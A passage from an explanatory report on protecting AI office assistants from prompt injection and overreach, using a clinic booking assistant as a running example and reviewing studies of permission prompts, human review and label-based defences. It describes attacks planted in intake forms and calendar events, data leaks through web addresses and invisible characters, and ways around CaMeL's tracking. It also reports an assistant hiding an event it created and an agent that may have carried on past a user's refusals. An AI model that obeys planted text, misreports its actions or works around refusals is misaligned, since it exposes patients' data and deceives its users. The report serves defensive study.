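One way to reduce prompts is to let users decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, including reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

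Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

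| Result | Approve every action | Model screens actions first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when such an action reached a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |

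People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people using the design with a screening model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the prompt appears, so it is less cautious than it looks. Of the 148 actions beyond the request that went ahead under this design, participants had personally approved 133.

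Broad categories explain some of this. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user had asked for. But no request required the assistant to read private information, so a "never" rule there wouldn't have blocked any of them. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, though they couldn't know when they set the rule that no request would need it.

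Some of the approved actions may have been welcome. Every participant whose own rules triggered a prompt about the assistant's call to the airport approved the call, and many people would be glad of one. Yan's measure therefore records departures from the request, harmful or not. Other approvals are harder to explain that way. Before the task, Yan asked participants how they wanted the assistant to handle certain actions. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" for an action and was later prompted to approve it when it went beyond the request. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

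Approval fatigue can explain only part of these results, because the study took about 11 minutes and no one saw more than 18 prompts. The screening model correctly sent participants all seven actions that went beyond the request, and they approved nearly half of them. People may be inclined to approve a plausible suggestion even before repetition wears them down.

Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. An organisation that judges its safeguards by asking staff whether they feel in control may therefore be misled.

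The study was limited to a simulation of one day, with no real money or messages. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 people in the group. Because the three designs differed in several ways, the experiment can't show that writing rules caused people to approve more. For example, people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so those who did see such prompts may have been more permissive to begin with.

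### Narrower choices in ConLeash

A prompt that offers only "Allow" and "Always Allow" gives a tired user a bad choice. Someone who picks "Always Allow" for one harmless email also permits every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. ConLeash, a system by Li and colleagues, offers choices between these extremes.

ConLeash is a program that sits between an assistant and its tools. A language model classifies each tool call by the location and sensitivity of the data, the destination, and the effect, such as reading or deleting. Ordinary code then lets the call through without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier permission on all four counts. Otherwise the user sees a prompt with narrower and broader choices, such as one file or a whole folder, and the answer becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, which override any permission.

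Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 50 recorded work sessions from six developers, in which they counted 291 calls that crossed a boundary. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and a blanket "Always Allow" caught none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers counted crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, whereas auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves.

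The 16 participants each completed six tasks from recorded sessions, three with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the user's request. In one, the user asked it to email a project update to a client's staff, and it also tried to send confidential revenue figures to two outside contractors. Participants chose some form of "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues count the higher rate as a security gain because each ConLeash permission had a limited scope. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

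This is good evidence that people will use narrower permissions if the software offers them, but weaker evidence that they will make better decisions, because people can choose a narrow permission without reading it, just as they can with a broad one. One of the researchers moderated every session by video call, which probably made participants more attentive and perhaps more favorable to the new design.

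One likely reason broad permissions are so common is that people don't know what they cover. Li and colleagues described four situations in which an earlier "Always Allow" permitted something more serious. In every case, most participants said they had not expected this, and their median concern was the highest on the scale. The participants used AI agents, and most had clicked "Always Allow" themselves.

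Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them correctly. The failures came from vague wording, such as an instruction not to touch someone's photos. In a separate test, ConLeash could not enforce a rule against adding outside guests to calendar events, a limitation that would matter at the clinic. Its rules could not distinguish an organisation's own email addresses from others.

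### Predicting the user's answer

To reduce fatigue, Wu and colleagues instead propose software that learns a person's preferences and answers many of the prompts. Their model combines the person's earlier choices with those of people who have answered similarly. It was 85.1% accurate at predicting whether someone would always or never share a piece of data.

That figure should be compared with a baseline of 69.3%, the accuracy of a program that always answers "share", because people had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than the baseline. A record of one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, which put it clearly above the baseline.

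The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. The model wrongly predicted permission for 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share. Wu and colleagues suggest that it should decide only when it is confident and leave the other decisions to the user. With a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the model could decide only 25.9% of requests. If a user received 10,000 prompts a year, the model would answer about 2,600 of them, including about 145 wrongly, and leave more than 7,000 to the user.

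A deeper problem is that the model learns to copy people's choices, whether or not they were wise. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because their interviewees often clicked through familiar prompts when they were tired or in a hurry. Software trained on such clicks would reproduce the effects of fatigue. Wu and colleagues avoided some of this by collecting choices in a short study that encouraged people to think about privacy, but a product that learned from people's daily work would not have that advantage.

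### Believing the assistant's report

After an assistant acts, it usually gives the user a short account of what it did. The model generates this account like any other text, so it can be incomplete or false. In Miggo's attack, for example, Gemini created an event and left it out of its reply.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents doubted whether agents do what they claim to be doing. One interviewee trusted the tool but said "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a permitted way to continue or had bypassed the refusal. Yet 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did. The interviews suggest that this confidence is mostly about the results people can see.

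People can doubt an account without finding the mistake in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks and an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two it contained a mistake the check missed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

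Participants corrected the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five, so a high rating was almost no help in telling good reviews from bad ones. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

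In 65 of the 71 failures, the participant did something beyond the required check, but often this meant rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the mistake but didn't recognise what it meant.

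A receptionist can make the same error with a booking form. They might confirm that the patient's name is right and that the form was sent, but miss that the form lists the wrong knee for the scan. A useful check is to compare the field most likely to cause harm if wrong, in this case the knee, with the original intake form.

The experiment also tested how long people stay alert after an obvious failure. When a hidden mistake came immediately after a task with a failed check, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. This fits the idea that a single success can restore too much trust, but only six people had the intervening task. Their detection rate was also well below the roughly 39% seen before participants had encountered any failed check, so it may partly reflect chance or harder tasks.

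Programming differs from office work, and the detection rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate of 39% would not carry over to a clinic. Some conditions favoured the reviewers. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a mistake, and after the first three tasks the reviewers saw how their solutions had done. They then caught 51% of hidden mistakes, up from 28%, which suggests that feedback can help. Office workers rarely get feedback unless a patient or colleague complains.

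Other experiments found similar weaknesses. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts were generally less accurate when the researchers had planted errors than when the work was correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how to show users an agent's work. With a detailed list of steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. More confidence without more accuracy can lead to overtrust, so a clinic shouldn't choose a product just because its reports are pleasant to read.

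### When people trust too little

*The Decision to Verify* argues that relying too little on a system can be as harmful as relying on it too much, although researchers have studied underreliance less. Some people hesitate to accept predictions from a system even when it is much more accurate than humans. A receptionist who retypes every booking because the assistant once made a mistake may introduce more errors than the assistant would have.

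People also withhold information that a task needs. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 91.1% of participants did so at least once. Participants refused to share a child's name in 65.1% of cases and passport information in 54.0%, although some of the tasks required such details. Some of these refusals were deliberate privacy choices, which people are entitled to make even if the assistant then can't finish the task.

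An organisation that distrusts an assistant can require approval for everything it does, but this can make the organisation less safe. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something every ten seconds cancelled out the speed that made the agent worth using. Users in that position look for a way to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Once users turn the prompts off, the organisation has less protection than a few prompts would have given, while its policy still describes a person checking each action.

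Users push back on approval requests when they have an opinion about what they're approving. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans probably need changes more often than single commands do, so the difference doesn't reflect attention alone. A receptionist who is asked to confirm one outside guest a week is more likely to wonder who the guest is than one who must confirm every calendar entry.

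## Which technical limits hold, and what they cost

People often approve harmful actions, so the clinic needs some limits that work when nobody is paying attention, and ordinary code can enforce them. If the guest field accepts only staff addresses, the assistant can't invite a stranger, even if text in an intake form tricks it into trying.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends limits of this kind in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection as fully as they fixed the similar flaw in databases. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use.

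David C also passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The clinic's assistant then couldn't open the physician's calendar while reading an intake form, because the patient can't open it. But it couldn't submit a booking form either, because patients aren't allowed to. Information-flow control allows finer distinctions.

### How labels stop a leak

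Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how the method works for an assistant. The researchers work at Microsoft, and their system is called FIDES. The software follows three steps:

1. It labels each piece of data at its source. The label records who may read the data and whether an outsider could have written it.
2. It carries the labels through each operation. If a sentence combines two facts, only people who may read both facts may read the sentence. If an outsider could have written either fact, the sentence is untrusted.
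3. It checks the labels before each tool call and blocks any call that breaks a rule.

Suppose the content of a tool call draws on the pieces of data x₁ to xₙ. Let S(x) be the set of people who may read x, and R the set of people who will receive the content. Let D be the data that determined which tool to use and where to send the content, and let T(d) be 1 if only trusted people could have written d, and 0 otherwise. The software allows the call only if

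R ⊆ S(x₁) ∩ S(x₂) ∩ … ∩ S(xₙ), and T(d) = 1 for every d in D.

Every recipient of a message must have the right to read everything that went into it, and no outsider may influence which tool the assistant uses or where it sends the message. Outsiders may still influence the content, because a booking has to include what the patient wrote.

Suppose the receptionist asks for a knee scan at the partner clinic, so R contains only the partner. The clinic has labelled the patient's name and injury as readable by staff and the partner, and the antidepressant as readable by staff only.

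| Part of the tool call | Where it comes from | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination: the partner clinic | Receptionist's request | Only staff could have written it | Allowed |
| Part to be scanned: right knee | Injury field of the intake form | The partner may read it | Allowed |
| Other remarks: a summary of the form | Injury and antidepressant | {staff, partner} ∩ {staff} = {staff}, which leaves out the partner | Blocked |
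| Destination: a clinic named in the form | Patient's remarks | An outsider wrote it | Blocked |

The software gives the same answer however an attacker words the planted text, and it doesn't need to recognise an attack or understand what an antidepressant is.

When a model reads the whole form at once, nobody can tell exactly which words influenced which part of its answer, so the software has to give the whole answer the strictest label. Once the model had read about the antidepressant, even the patient's name would be readable only by staff, and the clinic couldn't book the scan. A practical system must therefore control which text each model sees.

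### Six ways to separate planning from reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
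|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content or recipients of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
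| Dual LLM | A planning model uses tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | Change the text that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Change values inside the program, but not its steps |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text that later steps don't need | Influence the steps before the deletion |

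The researchers support these designs with ten case studies but no measurements. In the case of a booking assistant, they suggest hiding the descriptions of calendar events from the agent when it looks for free time. This would have stopped Miggo's attack on Gemini, which placed its instructions in an event description. An earlier attack used event titles, so a clinic should hide those too and let the assistant see only which times are free or busy.

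### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines labels with code written in advance. At the clinic, its planning model would receive only the receptionist's request. It would write a program that fetches the intake form, uses a quarantined model to extract which knee is injured, enters the answer in the booking form and sends that form to the named clinic. An interpreter would run the program, track each value's label and check the rules before each tool call. A sentence in the intake form could make the quarantined model return the wrong knee, but it couldn't add a step that emails the physician's calendar to a stranger.

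FIDES keeps the usual cycle, in which the model reads each result before choosing the next step. It hides a result from the planning model only if reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. For example, a user might ask an assistant to check three emails and create an event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model can query a quarantined model about whether any of the emails does so, and limit the answer to "yes" or "no". This leaves almost no room for an instruction in the answer. An attacker can still make the answer "yes", so a rule that lets the assistant act on it leaves that risk in place.

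The labels in FIDES block direct copying but not every inference. If the assistant created a certain kind of event only for patients with a heart condition, anyone who saw the event could work out the diagnosis, even though the assistant copied nothing from the form. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would stop the assistant from doing almost anything visible to outsiders once it had read private data.

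CaMeL tries to track what a program's values reveal about secret data, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows ways around this tracking. For example, a program can set a public variable to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns a program after a failure, and the rerun begins without the earlier labels. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. These gaps in the code weaken the rules it enforces, though an outsider would find them hard to exploit because the model that writes the program doesn't read outside text.

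Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that its labels cover every program an agent can write in it. They verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean, and the verified program is the one that runs the agent. The guarantee depends on developers labelling the sources correctly and putting checks on the tools that matter.

### Security and completed work on AgentDojo

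Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, which also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. In Costa and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent. With label checks, none succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent, once the researchers had removed cases that AgentDojo misjudged. The two therefore differed only in how many tasks they could still complete. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

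| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES scored about eight points higher than the ordinary agent with checks. But a clinic deciding whether to add protection would care more about the 34 points FIDES lost compared with the agent with no checks. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

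The perfect security score also depended on labels based on known attacks. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A clinic has to label its fields without knowing which one an attacker will choose.

Two groups compared CaMeL with newer systems in 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026) covers all of AgentDojo and includes Progent in its comparison, which restricts an agent's tool calls with programmable rules. Garby and colleagues, whose own agent is called Randori, used only the banking tasks, and the table gives their results with GPT-5.2.

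| System | Tasks | Completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | All | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Progent | All | 60.8% | 24 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | All | 60.8% | 4 of 629 |
| CaMeL, checks off | Banking | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks on | Banking | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | Banking | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

Randori first tries out its program in an artificial environment, where outside text can't influence it. To allow some tasks that strict labels forbid, it may mark certain outside data as acceptable for a purpose, but only before it reads the data. Both successful attacks came from one such task, in which the user told the agent to pay a bill as described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file.

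CaMeL's low completion rates should be treated with some caution, because both groups were presenting rival systems. Its results also depend on careful preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing an example, so someone must document the output's format in advance. The banking test was small, with 16 tasks run three times each, and the 95% confidence interval around Randori's 75% extends almost 19 points in each direction.

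With its label checks off, CaMeL still stopped all but one of 240 attacks in AgentDojo. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it. The label checks seem to reduce completed tasks by almost half while preventing very few of AgentDojo's attacks, but those attacks are fixed. Attackers who could revise their wording broke most of the defences that rely on training and filters. Label checks don't depend on wording, so they are mainly useful against attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain.

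AgentDojo may also make protected agents look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) extends it with tasks in which the agent must change its plans as it works. Under attack, GPT-4o without a defence completed about half the tasks on both tests. With most of the five defences tested, it stayed above 50% on AgentDojo, but its completion rate on AgentDyn fell sharply whichever defence was added.

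Other recent work is more encouraging. *Environment Steering* (2026) compares a system called Data Flow Control with nine defences, including CaMeL and Progent, and reports that it improved both safety and task completion in nearly all its tests. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which checks an agent's program for forbidden flows before running it. TACIT blocked every AgentDojo attack except one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review recommending another. TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without a separate planning model.

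Protection also makes agents slower and more expensive to run. In tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a version of CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as an unprotected agent. A version of FIDES used about 30 times as many, because it sent the planning model the full history at every step. A calendar assistant takes fewer steps, so the difference would probably be smaller.

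### Failures that correct checks allow

Even a perfect check only enforces the labels people give it. If the clinic labels the "available times" field as readable by the partner, and a patient writes "not Thursdays, because of therapy" there, the software will send the remark because the label applies to everything in the field. Software can also lose a label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

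Permitted data can also reach the wrong person through a permitted address. The rule treats the partner clinic as one reader, so it can't prevent a curious employee there from opening the booking. It also can't detect that a stranger has bought the clinic's expired web domain.

A permitted action can still include harmful content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a manager. If the plan fixes the recipient, text planted in the calendar can't change who receives the message, but it can change its contents. An attacker who is the intended recipient of a reply could also get the assistant to hide private data in it using invisible characters. At the clinic, planted text could make a booking form describe the wrong knee or include an instruction to the partner clinic's assistant.

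Some tasks cannot be done without the access that makes them dangerous. For example, if a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document, the document must influence what the agent does. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise think that an email and calendar assistant should very rarely need outside text to choose its actions. Office assistants are therefore better suited to strict limits, and a clinic should expect such limits to block less work than the banking results suggest.

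Developers can recover lost tasks by relaxing some labels, as Randori does, but each exception gives attackers an opportunity. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that researchers still lack good rules for deciding when relaxing a label is safe. David C says more bluntly that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

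### PrivacyFlow's use of judgement

Labels require someone to decide in advance who may know each fact. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) has a model make that decision for each task. Before the agent acts, PrivacyFlow rates how sensitive the request is and lists the facts that each recipient would receive. It then predicts what each recipient could infer from those facts and compares the information flows with the norms of contextual integrity. Finally, it approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user. It can also shorten a message or make it less specific.

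The prediction step addresses disclosures that look harmless individually. In an early trial, a meeting agenda mentioned deviations from a procedure and "remediation actions". It didn't mention the confidential audit behind them, but the manager under review could have inferred that there was one.

The researchers tested six models on 986 sequences of office tasks, with four to eight tasks in each. The models avoided any leak in 13.0% to 52.9% of the sequences without PrivacyFlow, and in 58.8% to 81.7% with it. The effect on helpfulness varied by model. On a scale where 1 means the agent did everything the user wanted, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 0.970 to 0.942, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.902 to 0.716. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, runs using PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens as runs without it.

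PrivacyFlow gives the agent a list of approved facts, but no code prevents the agent from sending others. The main tests contained no attackers, so they don't show whether the planning model would resist a lie in an intake form. The researchers examined 200 of the remaining failures and found that half came from sending more detail than the task needed, such as a full street address when a ZIP code would do.

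Asking the user can make the results look better than they are. GPT-5.4 asked for guidance on 89.4% of steps. If every approved request counts as a success, its share of leak-free and reasonably useful sequences rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. But a model simulated the user and accepted most proposals.

PrivacyFlow would work best inside a limit that code enforces. At the clinic, labels could keep the antidepressant out of booking forms, and PrivacyFlow could check the fields the partner may read for remarks about therapy.

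### Checks in the network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, August 2026) proposes moving the checks entirely out of the agent. A small separate program, called a sidecar, would handle each of the agent's requests and could allow it, remove part of it, refuse it or ask the user. A central system that the agent can't reach would set the rules. The agent would have no access by default and would get temporary permission for each task, limited to a particular destination, type of data and purpose.

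Under the proposal, fixed rules would settle clear cases, such as whether a destination is on the allowlist. A model would judge cases that depend on context, such as whether a medical detail belongs in a message, but an attacker might deceive that model too. The proposal is meant as a reference design to guide further work, not a finished product.

This approach suits an organisation that runs its own agents. It would help the clinic less if the assistant ran on its maker's servers, because many requests would never cross the clinic's network. In several of the attacks on Copilot, for example, the data left through Microsoft's servers. The clinic would have to ask the maker to install the checks on its own servers.

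### Simpler limits

Meta's Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three risky properties, needs no labels or special interpreter. For an email assistant, Meta suggests reading only messages from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the message. The clinic can't give up intake forms or patient data, so it would have to restrict what the assistant sends. An agent may also switch configurations during a session. For example, it could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

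The rule is easy to apply but much coarser than labels, because it doesn't distinguish information about the knee from information about the antidepressant. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. A clinic can make up for some of these weaknesses with ordinary restrictions on individual tools.

**Restricted parameters** are the least burdensome of these limits. Besides limiting guests to staff, the clinic can fill event titles from a template, so that planted text can't get a diagnosis into them. A rejected guest is also a useful warning of a possible attack. David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine their text.

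**Permissions for one task** limit the assistant to the records that task needs. If the receptionist names one patient, the software can give the assistant access to only that patient's form, then withdraw access when the booking is complete. The drawback is that the assistant can't search all the forms to find, say, everyone waiting for a scan.

**Short-lived tokens** limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that a long-lived key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone with a copy can use the service. The Drift thief exported data over ten days. If each token had lasted an hour and Drift had stored no refresh tokens, the thief would have had to keep returning for new tokens. The drawback is that staff have to sign in more often, and NIST cautions that people will share credentials unless the secure method is also the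 easy one.

A short-lived token still doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and whether its task is within bounds. Standards for doing this are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST accepted comments on the draft until April 2026.

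**Blocking automatic loading** closes the route that image attacks use. The clinic can show answers as plain text and turn off link previews in the calendar. For assistants that must read web pages, Meta suggests opening only addresses from trusted sources, never addresses the agent has written itself. That restriction would have stopped CoSnitch, which made Copilot add private data to a web address.

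Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes and sabotage. The calendar software could wait ten minutes before notifying guests, giving staff time to correct a wrong date. But nobody can take back a diagnosis that an outsider has read, so the delay has to come before the message is sent.

**Requiring approval only when data leaves the clinic** keeps prompts few enough for people to read. The receptionist would confirm booking forms but not ordinary staff events. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an internal message can also do harm, for example by asking a colleague to approve something dangerous. The clinic should therefore restrict the text of events that need no approval.

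### The redesigned clinic assistant

The clinic can combine these limits by splitting the assistant's work into two jobs, one to book the scan and one to schedule the follow-up. The two jobs share no text except the receptionist's request.

The booking job opens one patient's intake form. The patient has chosen available times from a list instead of typing them, and ordinary code copies these into the booking form with the name, date of birth and mobile number. A quarantined model reads only the description of the injury. It chooses "left" or "right" and writes the reason for the scan in up to 150 characters. Staff answer the questions about implants and medication, because an omission could injure the patient. The receptionist selects the partner clinic from a list and sees the model's two entries beside the patient's own words before confirming.

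The calendar job can read only when people are free or busy. It chooses a time, and ordinary code creates an event with a fixed title, guests from the staff list and a link to the patient's record. Only people with access to the record can open the link. The clinic shows all the assistant's answers as plain text, which prevents data from leaking through the web page.

| Flow | After the redesign |
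|---|---|
| Intake form to booking form | Remains, for selected fields only |
| Calendar to event | Remains, for free and busy times only |
| Intake form to event | Closed, because the calendar job can't read forms |
| Calendar to booking form | Closed, because the booking job can't read calendars |

An attacker originally had eight routes, combining two places to plant text with four flows, and now has one. Text planted in an intake form can still affect that patient's own booking, but it can't reach another patient's form, a calendar or an outside address. A stranger's invitation can no longer steer the model, because the calendar job never receives the invitation's text. The invitation might still make a physician look busy, so the software should ignore invitations that nobody has accepted.

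The clinic also has to protect the calendar token, because permission to create events often includes permission to read them. It could keep the token on its own server, in a small program that lets the assistant only list free times and create standard events. A thief who broke into the systems of the assistant's maker could then do only those two things, instead of getting access to every calendar. The clinic would have to maintain the program, and a thief who broke into the clinic's server could still take the token.

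The redesign stops the assistant from doing some useful work. It can't add an outside specialist to an appointment, explain in an event why the patient is coming, search all the forms or respond to an unusual request in the remarks box. It also can't move the follow-up when the partner clinic changes the scan date, so the receptionist has to make a new request. If the two medical questions and the comparison take 80 seconds per booking, staff at a clinic with 25 bookings a day spend about 33 minutes a day on them.

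The one open route still carries some risk. The reason given for the scan could be false, or contain a private detail or an instruction to the partner's assistant. Someone could submit a form in another person's name. The partner could also misuse data it was entitled to receive, which no limit at the clinic would prevent.

The model could also choose the wrong knee, and a tired receptionist could miss the error. Instead of letting the model choose, the clinic can have the patient tick "left" or "right" on the intake form and use ordinary code to copy the answer. The patient could still tick the wrong box, but planted text couldn't change the answer.
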